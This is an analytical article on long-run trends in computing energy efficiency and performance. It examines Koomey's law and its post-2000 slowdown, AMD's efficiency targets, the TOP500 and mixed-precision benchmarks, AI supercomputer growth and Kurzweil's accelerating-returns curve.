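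Packages will keep growing for some time. chippub reports in *Chips Getting Bigger and Bigger* that TSMC plans packages 14 times the size of the reticle limit for 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. Ten dies like Rubin's would bring the transistor count to 1.7 trillion, five times Rubin's, in two years. If Rubin uses more than 1,000 watts, as HWCooling expects, such a package would need more than 5 kilowatts.

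Building and cooling it at a reasonable price may not be possible. HWCooling cites reports that Nvidia has cancelled a four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a rumour that the 144-GPU rack has slipped from 2027 to 2028.

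## Koomey's law and the successive measures of energy efficiency

A package that uses several kilowatts is expensive to power and cool, so buyers care how much calculation they get for each unit of electricity. The best-known trend in this measure is Koomey's law, named after Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, from vacuum tubes through separate transistors to microprocessors. For personal computers alone, it had doubled every 1.52 years since 1975. Microsoft and Intel paid for the study, and each employed one of its four authors. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) reported the result under the name "Koomey's law".

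### Putting ENIAC and a laptop on one scale

Koomey's metric describes a computer working flat out:

computations per kilowatt-hour = computations in an hour at full load / kilowatt-hours used in that hour.

ENIAC, an electronic computer announced in 1946, used 150 kilowatts and did about 18 computations a second on the study's scale, or 437 per kilowatt-hour. A 2008 MacBook laptop did 13.3 billion a second on 28 watts, or 1.7 quadrillion per kilowatt-hour, about four trillion times as many as ENIAC.

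These figures depend on what counts as a computation. MIT Technology Review credits ENIAC with a few hundred calculations a second, many times the study's figure. The study's scale comes from Nordhaus, who had rated more than 200 computers by combining benchmarks that became more demanding as computing tasks did. The 2011 paper grew out of a report to the two sponsors by Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, which explains the procedure. If Nordhaus had rated a machine and somebody had measured its power, they used both numbers. If he hadn't rated it, they estimated its speed from a similar machine that he had:

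speed of new machine = speed of reference machine × (score of new machine / score of reference machine).

Three Dell computers served as references, one for machines up to 1993, one for 1999 to 2004 and one for 2005 to 2009. Ideally, the scores would come from programs that the machines actually ran, but only about six of the machines had results on SPEC, the common benchmark suite. For most of the others, Koomey and colleagues used theoretical ratings of processor performance. On the machines that had both, the theoretical ratings gave speeds between 8% lower and 20% higher than SPEC did, which is good agreement, though on a small sample.

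Koomey and his colleagues accepted only measurements of power, because the figure printed on a computer's power supply is typically two or three times what the machine uses. Some of the measurements were improvised. According to the slides of Koomey's 2010 talk, *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, he tested old machines in Microsoft's computer archive and in his in-laws' basement. For some modern computers, "full load" meant opening 15 browser windows in quick succession. For a handful of machines from around 2001 he had only idle power, so he added 20 watts. Three computers had powerful graphics processors, and for these he counted the electricity the graphics processor used but none of its calculations. That was reasonable for office computers in 2009, but it means the original law does not cover the chips that now train AI models.

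None of this affects the overall result much, since an error of 20% or even a factor of two is small compared with a trillions-fold gain.

### What the single line hid

The line fits the 76 machines in the 2009 report with an R² of 0.983, so it accounts for 98.3% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. R² is this high because the total rise in efficiency is enormous compared with the scatter around the line, but the scatter is still large. The typical machine is a factor of 3.4 away from the line, equivalent to almost three years of progress. In 1960 alone, the most efficient machine in the data did about 70 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient.

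Koomey and colleagues also fitted shorter periods. The two bottom rows come from splitting the last period at 2000, which they didn't do, and fitting a line to each part using the machines in their table.

| Period | Machines | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–2009, all machines | 76 | 1.57 years |
| 1946–1958, mostly vacuum tubes | 10 | 1.35 years |
| 1958–1963, change to transistors | 19 | 1.18 years |
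| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 years |
| 1981–2009 | 45 | 1.53 years |
| 1981–1999 (refit) | 15 | about 1.4 years |
| 2000–2009 (refit) | 30 | about 2.6 years |

Efficiency doubled faster in each of the four published sub-periods than over the whole period. This is possible because the trend lines for the sub-periods don't meet. The line for 1981 onwards starts at about a third of the level where the previous one ends, because the sample shifts from machines such as a Cray supercomputer to home computers such as the Commodore 64. The join between the eras is also the least well-supported part of the curve, with only five machines between 1963 and 1981.

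The slowdown after 2000 is easy to miss on the chart. After nine years of doubling every 2.6 years instead of every 1.57, efficiency is a factor of five below trend, but that gap is only about 5% of the height of a chart that spans more than 12 orders of magnitude. The slowdown is easier to see in the individual points, since all nine machines from 2000 and 2001 lie above the trend line for the whole period and ten of the eleven from 2008 and 2009 lie below it.

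Koomey found the slowdown himself. In his 2016 blog post *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he explains that he hadn't examined the years after 2000 in detail for the original paper, and that reanalysis of the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years. New data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower line. He had estimated 2.7 years in a 2015 piece, *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*.

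Koomey and Sam Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, wrote in Electronic Design in 2016 that efficiency improves 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but only 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. With the unrounded doubling times of 1.57 and 2.6 years, the gains are 83-fold and 14-fold. In 2011 Koomey and colleagues still expected the power needed for a fixed task to halve every year and a half, although improvement had slowed from that rate about a decade earlier.

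In *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, Koomey (2017) attributes the slowdown to the end of the voltage cuts that were part of Dennard scaling. While voltages fell in step with dimensions, each new generation of chips cut the energy per switch by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. At a fixed voltage, the factor is only 1.4. With a new generation every two years, energy per switch would halve every 1.4 years with the voltage cuts and every 4.1 years without them. The measured 2.6 years is between the two, which is plausible because voltages stopped falling gradually and designers found other savings, such as using several slower cores.

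*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, still quotes the old rate for Koomey's law, a doubling roughly every 1.57 years, and warns that the trend might not hold for long. According to Koomey's own analysis, that rate stopped holding about 25 years before the paper appeared.

### Typical-use efficiency

Based on a battery-life benchmark for business laptops, Koomey and Naffziger estimate that computers typically run at their peak 1% to 2% of the time. They therefore proposed a different metric, typical-use efficiency, which is the number of computations a device does in a year divided by the electricity it uses that year, including while idle.

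Nobody had an agreed way of counting a year's computations, so in practice they used a ratio of two indices:

typical-use efficiency = index of peak performance / index of average power over the year.

Suppose a laptop uses 40 watts at full speed for 2% of the time and 5 watts when idle for the rest. Its average power is 0.8 + 4.9 = 5.7 watts, most of it idle power. Cutting the idle power to 1 watt lowers the average to about 1.8 watts, so typical-use efficiency improves 3.2-fold and a battery lasts about 3.2 times as long, even though peak efficiency is unchanged.

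The typical-use efficiency of AMD's laptop processors doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. In tests on SPECpower, a benchmark that records power at different loads, the typical-use efficiency of servers also doubled every 1.7 years from 2009 to 2016, while their peak efficiency doubled only every 2.9 years. Koomey and Naffziger projected a doubling every 1.5 years for 2008 to 2020, partly from AMD's plans for future products, and wrote that such gains had put the industry "back on the Moore's Law curve for at least a few more years".

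The new metric suits phones, laptops, office computers and lightly used servers. Koomey had a good reason for it before he noticed the slowdown, because the 2011 paper already warned that peak efficiency ignores idle power and that business servers approach full load only 5% to 15% of the time. He and Naffziger also reported both rates side by side, so readers could see that growth in peak efficiency had slowed. But the new metric's doubling time of about 1.5 years can't be treated as continuing the old one. Both metrics exist for the same AMD processors between 2008 and 2016, and they grow at clearly different rates, so they fail the overlap test.

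Typical-use efficiency overstates progress because part of the gain can happen only once. In the laptop example, removing idle power entirely would improve efficiency 7.1-fold, and after that, only better peak efficiency would bring further gains. Koomey and Naffziger acknowledged this and expected active power to dominate a laptop's energy use again during the 2020s.

The formula also assumes that people do more computing in proportion to the speed of their machines. Suppose the laptop's processor becomes twice as fast at the same power, but its owner writes the same emails. The processor is then busy for 1% of the time instead of 2%, and average power falls by 6%, from 5.7 watts to 5.35, while the index at least doubles.

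For servers, Koomey and Naffziger divided peak performance by the power used at 10% load, a reasonable load to assume for a server in an ordinary company. They noted that Google, Microsoft and Amazon run their servers much harder, so efficiency there improves at about the same slower rate as peak efficiency. The metric would fit AI training even less well, because its operators try to keep every processor busy.

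The savings in idle power have since partly reversed. In *16 Years of SPEC Power*, Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues analysed 676 test results for servers with Intel and AMD processors. An idle server used on average 70.1% as much power as a fully loaded one in 2006 and only 15.7% in 2017, but the share rose to 25.7% in 2024. They couldn't establish why, but one suspicion is that every additional core has its own background tasks, which keep waking the processor. The averages may not represent all servers sold, because manufacturers choose which results to submit. But the reversal is in idle power, whose earlier fall had made typical-use efficiency grow so fast.

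### AMD's three goals

AMD has turned energy efficiency into a series of public targets. The device, the metric and the base year are different each time.

| Goal | Device and workload | Target | Doubling time of target | Claimed result | Doubling time of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | Laptop processor, typical use | 25-fold | 15.5 months | 31.7-fold | 14.4 months |
| 2020–2025 | Server node with one processor and four GPUs, scientific computing and AI training | 30-fold | 12.2 months | 37.9-fold | 11.4 months |
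| 2024–2030 | Rack, AI training and use | 20-fold | 16.7 months | 4-fold by mid-2026 | 12 months |

The laptop result in AMD (2022) depends on the typical-use metric. If peak efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years, it would have risen about fivefold in those six years. The further sixfold gain would have come from lower idle power and the other things the metric counts.

For the 2025 goal, AMD switched to devices that run at full load, where peak efficiency matters again. *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* describes the calculation. Engineers measure how fast a node multiplies large matrices and divide that speed by the rated power of the whole node. Scientific computing uses 64-bit numbers, and AI training uses shorter ones, such as 16-bit formats. AMD then weights the gains in scientific computing and AI training by the electricity it expects each kind of node to use worldwide in 2025,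 with an allowance for cooling and other data-centre overheads. AI gets 87% of the weight, so most of the score comes from arithmetic on the shorter numbers. AMD updated the weights every year as AI grew, so the formula changed during the period it measured.

The base year also contributed to the gain. Efficiency rose 3.9-fold in the first year alone, when AMD replaced the base system's GPU with the next model. From 2021 to 2025 it rose 9.7-fold, doubling every 15 months. This is still fast, but the goal required a doubling every 12.2 months.

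For its 2030 goal, AMD measures a whole rack. Performance is no longer arithmetic speed alone but a weighted mix of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between GPUs. The weights are 70%, 10% and 20% for training a model, and 35%, 50% and 15% for inference (running the trained model). AMD changed these weights in 2026, citing experience with newer racks and models. Unlike the 2025 goal, the 2030 goal excludes power for cooling outside the rack.

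The numbers also get shorter over time. AMD assumes the following shares of calculations for its racks.

| Length of numbers | Training, 2024 | Training, 2026 | Inference, 2024 | Inference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93% | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| 8-bit | 7% | 32% | 34% | 45% |
| 4-bit | 0% | 3% | 0% | 40% |

If halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, the same chip would do 75% more inference calculations per second with the 2026 mix than with the 2024 mix, and 18% more training calculations. With AMD's weights applied, an unchanged rack would score roughly 20% better. The gain is real if AI models work equally well with shorter numbers, as developers increasingly find. But AMD extrapolated a trend to get the training shares and relied on its engineers' judgement for the inference shares, and the score depends on both.

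AMD announced in 2026 that it had reached an estimated fourfold gain in energy efficiency, ahead of the roughly threefold gain planned for that point. In 2025 it had been behind schedule, with a 1.7-fold gain against a planned 1.9. The 2026 figure combines measured arithmetic speeds with modelled data, because full results for the newest GPU weren't available by mid-August. AMD expects the final measurements to come within 5% of the estimate. Even a 5% shortfall would leave the gain ahead of schedule, so the choice of metric matters much more than the modelling.

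The two data-centre goals overlap for one year, and both use the same pair of GPUs, the MI300X in 2024 and the MI355X in 2025. On the node metric, efficiency rose from 28.29 to 37.85 times the 2020 level, a gain of 34%, which corresponds to a doubling every 29 months. On the rack metric it rose 70%, or a doubling every 16 months. The overlap is short, and AMD's updated weights make the node figure less exact, but the rack metric evidently shows a larger gain for the same change of GPU.

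AMD also advertises that two of its racks in 2030 will do the work of 570 racks from 2024, a reduction of almost 300-fold. This exceeds the 20-fold gain in efficiency because each 2030 rack will use far more power. AMD's figures for a two-week training run imply about 47 kilowatts per rack in 2024 and 670 kilowatts in 2030. Using the number of racks to measure efficiency would therefore overstate the gain by a factor of about 14.

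AMD commissioned Koomey to analyse the industry's past progress and to refine the method for the 2030 goal, and it cites his validation of the method for both data-centre goals. He lists AMD, Intel and Microsoft among his clients. His involvement makes it more likely that the formulas are sensible and that AMD publishes them, and AMD's notes are unusually detailed. But his work isn't an independent audit, because AMD selects the systems, measures their speed and supplies the forecasts.

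### Supercomputers as a check

Supercomputers are a useful comparison because they run near full load and because the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest ones, scores them all on the same benchmark. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the maximum efficiency of the ranked machines doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. That is a gain of about 21-fold per decade, compared with 83-fold at Koomey's original rate.

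The study covers 9,682 entries from 30 lists, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024). The university calls these entries computers, but many must be repeats, since a machine stays on the list as long as it ranks among the top 500. Repeats should matter little for a trend in the maximum. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey reports work with Naffziger that counted each machine once, in the year it started operating. They found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019, whether they looked at the top machine, the top 10% or all of them. The two studies agree closely, so AMD's involvement in one of them evidently didn't change the answer much.

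| Peak efficiency of | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Koomey's sample, mostly PCs and servers | 2000–2009 | 2.6 years |
| Servers on SPECpower | 2009–2016 | 2.9 years |
| Supercomputers (Koomey and Naffziger) | 2009–2019 | 2.1 years |
| Supercomputers (Prieto and colleagues) | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years |

Product specifications suggest an even slower pace for GPUs alone. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) draws on more than 4,000 processors and concludes that GPU calculations per watt doubled about every three to four years.

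AMD's targets are therefore much faster than the general trend in peak efficiency, as AMD intends. Its announcement describes a fourfold gain in two years as more than double the historical trend, which implies that efficiency historically took more than two years to double, as it did for the supercomputers. Better engineering may explain part of AMD's faster pace, since GPUs for AI have improved quickly. But on the node metric, which is closest to the measure used in the supercomputer studies, AMD's latest step corresponds to a doubling every 2.4 years, almost the same as Prieto's rate.

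Physical limits could end the trend in peak efficiency within a few decades. In 2011 Koomey and colleagues were optimistic because the physicist Richard Feynman had estimated that the computers of 1985 could become 100 billion times as efficient. Efficiency had improved by only a factor of 40,000 since 1985, which left a factor of 2.5 million. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates much less room for present chip technology, with a 50% chance that improvement stops by the time efficiency reaches 207 times that of Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU. That gain would take about 18 years at the supercomputers' pace and less than 11 at the pace of AMD's rack goal. The limit applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers, so a metric that also counts 8-bit and 4-bit calculations could keep rising for a while after 16-bit efficiency had stopped improving.

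## The TOP500 list and mixed-precision benchmarks

The studies of supercomputer efficiency drew their data from the TOP500, which is updated every June and November. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes the list as "the defining yardstick" for supercomputing performance since 1993. Every machine runs the same kind of test, so the list is one of the best ways to see whether a long trend has slowed. But owners decide whether to submit their machines, and many of the largest computers now mostly do a kind of arithmetic that the test doesn't measure.

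### What Linpack measures

The test is High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which the computer solves n linear equations with n unknowns, written Ax = b. A is a dense n × n table of numbers, meaning that almost none of them are zero. The computer first factorises A into two triangular tables, L and U, whose product is A. It then solves Ly = b and then Ux = y, which is easy because each equation in a triangular system adds only one new unknown.

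Factorising takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the two easy solves take about 2n². With a million unknowns, factorising is 99.9997% of the work. The score is the number of operations divided by the time. The rules require 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or a thousand petaflops.

TOP500 (2026) reports that the November 2026 list has the same top ten as the June list. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, ranks first at 2.198 exaflops, about 80% of its theoretical peak.

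### Growth before and after 2008

Koomey and Naffziger found that the speed of the fastest system doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009 and every 2.3 years from 2009 to 2019. Growth in the speed of the 500th system, which sets the entry level for the list, slowed at about the same time. It was 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that, according to the November 2014 edition of TOP500's *Highlights*. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 systems slowed later, around June 2013, according to The Next Platform (2019).

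| Doubling time of | Before the slowdown | After it | Recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest system | 12 months (2002–2009) | 28 months (2009–2019) | 30 months (2020–2026) |
| 500th system | 13 months (1994–2008) | 19 months (2008–2014) | 34 months (2014–2026) |
| All 500 together | Faster than Moore's law | 36 months (2013–2014) | 24 months (2014–2026) |

The recent rates use only the first and last scores of each period. For the fastest system, these are 0.416 exaflops for Japan's Fugaku in June 2020, according to Saylor Academy, and 2.198 exaflops for LineShine in June 2026. The other rows use the November lists. The 500th system's score rose from 153.6 teraflops in 2014, according to TOP500's announcement of that list, to 2,857 teraflops in 2026, and the total rose from 309 petaflops to 19,570 petaflops.

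Prieto and colleagues found faster growth, with performance doubling every 1.85 years from 2008 to 2023. That period includes Frontier, an American machine that Koomey and Naffziger had expected to be well above their trend line. Both rates are far slower than doubling every year.

If the 500th system's performance had grown 90% a year from November 2014, it would have reached about 340 petaflops by November 2026. Going by the scores in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), only about a dozen machines on the new list were that fast.

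Growth in the list's combined speed slowed later than growth at the entry level because a few machines dominate the total, and the top ten now account for half of it. HPCwire (2015) noted that growth would have looked even slower without the large machines added at the top between 2011 and 2013. It also reported that average speed had grown about 55% a year since 2013, which is hard to reconcile with the published totals. TOP500's *Highlights* (June 2014) reported that the total rose from 223 to 274 petaflops in a year, or 23%.

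### Why the list slowed

Performance growth on the TOP500 list slowed in 2008 and again in 2013. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling (The Next Platform, 2019), and the dates fit, since the scaling was fading at about that time. Once chips stopped getting faster at the same power, a faster supercomputer needed more chips, more electricity and a bigger budget.

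Supercomputers had always grown partly by adding chips, which TOP500 gives as the reason the list's total speed once outpaced Moore's law. It found no definitive cause for the slowdown. Between June 2014 and June 2026, the average number of cores per system rose sevenfold, from about 43,000 to 305,000, and the total speed rose 68-fold. About 18% of growth a year came from more cores and 21% a year from faster cores. This split is rough because a core in a graphics processor differs from a core in an ordinary processor.

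Owners also keep their machines longer. The system that came last in June 2014 had ranked 384th six months earlier, so about 116 systems were new, which the editors called the lowest turnover in two decades. In November 2026 only 27 were new. Replacing the whole list would take a little over two years at 116 new systems per edition, and more than nine years at 27.

Longer replacement cycles directly slow growth in the list's entry level, the performance of the 500th system, because old machines stay on the list. The longer cycles are partly a result of slower chip improvement, since owners have less reason to replace a machine when the next one is only slightly better. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* adds that some buyers delayed spending while they waited for exascale technology. A recession can't explain much of the slowdown, because the entry level kept growing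 at the slower rate long after the economy recovered.

The shortage of new systems in 2026 has a different cause. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying so much hardware that memory and other components have become hard to get. The list's editors say growth has moved to "AI factories", the huge data centres of a few American companies. Chips are still improving, but most now go to buyers who don't submit scores to the list.

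### How HPL-MxP gets 64-bit answers from short numbers

Many of those chips are fastest at arithmetic with short numbers. HPL-MxP, a companion to HPL, measures what a machine can do when it is allowed to mix long and short ones. It solves the same kind of equations to the same accuracy:

1. Factorise A into L and U using low precision, for example 16-bit numbers, which carry about three significant digits.
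2. Use L and U to get a rough solution x.
3. In 64-bit arithmetic, calculate how far off it is: r = b − Ax.
4. Use the same L and U to solve Ad = r, and add the correction d to x.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error is as small as 64-bit arithmetic would leave.

The equation 3x = 1 illustrates why this works. A computer with two-digit precision stores 1/3 as 0.33, so its first answer is x = 0.33. The exact remainder is 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. Multiplying this by the stored 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, and adding the correction to the first answer gives 0.3333. The next round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the stored value of 1/3 has only two.

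With n unknowns, factorising takes (2/3)n³ operations and a round of corrections takes about 4n². When n is a million, a round takes six millionths as many operations as factorising. The machine therefore does nearly all its arithmetic in short, fast number formats rather than slow 64-bit ones. The score is the number of operations in the ordinary method divided by the total time, so the extra rounds add to the time but not to the operation count.

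How well the trick works depends on the equations. Their condition number, κ, measures how strongly small errors in A or b change the solution. Each simple round of correction multiplies the remaining error by roughly κ × u, where u is the rounding error of the short numbers. For 16-bit numbers, u is about 0.0005, so a round cuts the error to a twentieth when κ is 100, but the corrections stop helping when κ is above about 2,000. Better correction methods can raise this limit. The benchmark uses equations with a small κ, unlike many scientific problems.

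### What "exascale" means on each benchmark

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives both scores for the June list.

| System | HPL (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
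| CHIE-4 (SoftBank, Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

Five computers are exascale on HPL, meaning they do at least 10¹⁸ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, counts a computer as exascale if it solves the equations as fast as a 64-bit machine of that speed would. All ten machines in TOP500's HPL-MxP ranking qualify. Fugaku scores about two exaflops on HPL-MxP but less than half an exaflop on HPL. CHIE-4, which has Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, ranks 21st on HPL but scores over three exaflops on HPL-MxP.

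The ranking also changes with the benchmark. LineShine beats El Capitan by about a fifth on HPL, but El Capitan is twice as fast on HPL-MxP. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* attributes the reversal to LineShine's design, which uses only CPUs and has no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic.

The same machines have run both benchmarks, so an overlap test is possible, and the two clearly fail it. From Fugaku to El Capitan, speed rises 4.1-fold on HPL and 8.4-fold on HPL-MxP. A chart that switched from Fugaku's HPL score to El Capitan's HPL-MxP score would show a 38-fold rise. No fixed conversion factor would correct the chart, because the ratio between the two scores ranges from 3.6 to 24.4. TOP500 publishes the two rankings side by side and still orders its main list by HPL, so readers can see that growth in HPL scores has slowed.

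### "AI exaflops" and the Lux supercomputer

Vendors often quote a third kind of number, the theoretical peak speed in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. They calculate it by multiplying the advertised speed of one chip by the number of chips, without running a benchmark.

Lux, which AMD and the US Department of Energy developed for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, entered the November 2026 list in 14th place. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak speeds, and The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives its HPL score.

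| Measure of Lux | Exaflops | Multiple of its HPL score |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, measured, 64-bit | 0.221 | 1 |
| Peak, 64-bit | 0.317 | 1.4 |
| Peak, 8-bit | 20 | 91 |
| Peak, 4-bit | 40 | 181 |

Lux's 4-bit peak is 18 times LineShine's HPL score, but LineShine is ten times as fast as Lux on HPL.

Shorter numbers explain only part of the jump. If speed doubled each time the length of the numbers was halved, going from 64 bits to 8 would make Lux eight times faster, but it is 63 times faster. The remaining factor of about eight probably comes from the design of AMD's chips, which have far more circuitry for short numbers than for 64-bit ones. A vendor can therefore raise its "AI exaflops" from one generation to the next by shifting circuitry from long numbers to short ones, even if the 64-bit speed barely changes.

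Whether each of these figures is fair depends on the work. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. That is too few for most physics but often enough for a neural network, where no single number matters much. AI developers have moved training from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic, so a 16-bit or 8-bit speed is a reasonable measure for training. The 4-bit speed suits only some uses of finished models, and even AMD assumes almost no 4-bit arithmetic in training.

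HPL-MxP is a fair measure for scientific problems that come down to large systems of well-behaved equations, because the 64-bit corrections guarantee an accurate answer. It is a poor measure for long simulations in which rounding errors build up from step to step and there is no quick way to check the result. 64-bit speed is still the better measure for those simulations.

But HPL has its own bias, because it keeps processors busy with arithmetic, while much scientific code spends most of its time waiting for data. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), which TOP500 also publishes, tests that kind of work. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1% of its HPL score. Fugaku ranks third on HPCG with 16 petaflops, but ninth on HPL.

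### Machines missing from the list

The TOP500 covers machines whose owners "happened to submit benchmark results", according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). Many of these machines used to be Chinese. Saylor Academy's text, apparently from around 2020, gives China 229 systems, far more than any other country. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives it 30 in June 2026. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives it 18 in November, compared with 163 for the United States.

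This does not mean that Chinese supercomputing has collapsed. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) notes that the system had never appeared on the list before it took first place. The growth rate of the "fastest system" therefore also depends on when a Chinese laboratory decides to report. Without LineShine, El Capitan would still lead and the doubling time since 2020 would be closer to three years.

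The list is also missing many large AI clusters. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in 2025 that the list had no scores for xAI's or OpenAI's machines. A few companies do take part, including Microsoft, whose Eagle is in seventh place. But xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips by March 2025, and El Capitan had only 22% of Colossus's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If HPL scores followed the same ratio, Colossus would score about eight exaflops, nearly four times LineShine's score and about 40% of the whole list's combined score. This estimate is rough because HPL depends on 64-bit circuits and on the network between the chips.

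Companies have little reason to run HPL, which can tie up an entire cluster and produces a score of almost no use to an AI developer's customers. The gap between the list and AI computing power keeps widening. The list's total grew 31% in the year to November 2026, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

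### Counting the AI supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, using company announcements, news searches and the TOP500. They fitted a line to the peak speed, in 16-bit arithmetic, of the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they were new. Peak speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

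That rate is a fitted average, and the record speed grew more slowly. Colossus in March 2025 was a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leader in January 2019, which is a doubling about every 13 months. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would have made it nearly 300 times as fast. Summit was one of a group of large scientific machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend line, so a fit starting in 2019 gives faster growth than a comparison of record-holders.

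Pilz and colleagues split the growth into 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times as much speed per chip. By their figures, the hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year, which suggests that speed per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, doubling roughly every 30 months. That is close to the rate at which the speed of the TOP500's fastest system has grown since 2009. Spending accounts for most of the difference between the two records, which fits their observation that governments raised supercomputer budgets slowly while AI companies raised theirs very fast.

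Their comparison with the TOP500 is less reliable. They cite a growth rate of 1.45-fold a year for the list's top machine between 1994 and 2023, which compounds to about 48,000-fold. But on TOP500's figures, the performance of the 500th-ranked system grew about 110,000-fold between 1994 and 2014. The 1.45-fold rate fits the years after 2008 much better than the whole period, so it is still a usable benchmark for 2019 to 2025 but understates how fast supercomputers used to improve.

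The dataset is also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's machines but none of Apple's. In the dataset, companies' share of the total rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, but their actual share may be higher because governments publish more than companies do.

The dataset also shows how much the choice of precision affects measured growth. The leading company-owned machines got 2.7 times as fast each year when all were measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and 3.0 times as fast when each was measured at whichever of 32, 16 or 8 bits it ran fastest. Over six years the difference compounds to a factor of 1.9, nearly the doubling in speed that halving the length of the numbers once would bring.

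## Kurzweil's curve across five computing technologies

The TOP500 goes back only to 1993. Ray Kurzweil's best-known chart covers more than a century, because it tracks what a fixed sum of money buys, whatever kind of machine is in use. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, took 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second each delivered per $1,000, in constant dollars. This measure is known as price-performance. He sorts the machines into five technologies, which he calls paradigms:

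- electromechanical machines, such as the punched-card equipment of the 1890 US census
- relays (switches moved by an electromagnet), as in a British code-breaking machine of the Second World War
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
- separate transistors, as in the computers used for the first space launches
- integrated circuits, as in personal computers

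Moore's law covers only the last of the five technologies. Kurzweil expected a straight line on a logarithmic chart but got a curve that bends upwards. By his account, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. A 10,000-fold gain takes about 40 years at the first rate and 13 at the last.

### The law of accelerating returns

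Kurzweil fitted the whole century with one formula. If S is calculations per second per $1,000,

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil's curve gives 0.00001 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900, or one every 28 hours, and 2.5 billion in 2000. Its doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

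His explanation, the law of accelerating returns, is that each generation of a technology helps to build the next. Any one technology follows an S-curve and runs out, and then a new one takes over. He applies the idea to biological evolution as well, but the mathematics concerns computers. The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), sets it out with V for computing power per unit of cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and constants c₁ to c₄:

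1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V. Together with step 1, this makes both grow by a constant percentage a year, which is an ordinary exponential.
3. Spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge grows in proportion to spending times computing power: dW/dt = c₂NV.

After step 3, the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N. It rises in proportion to spending, and that produces the upward bend.

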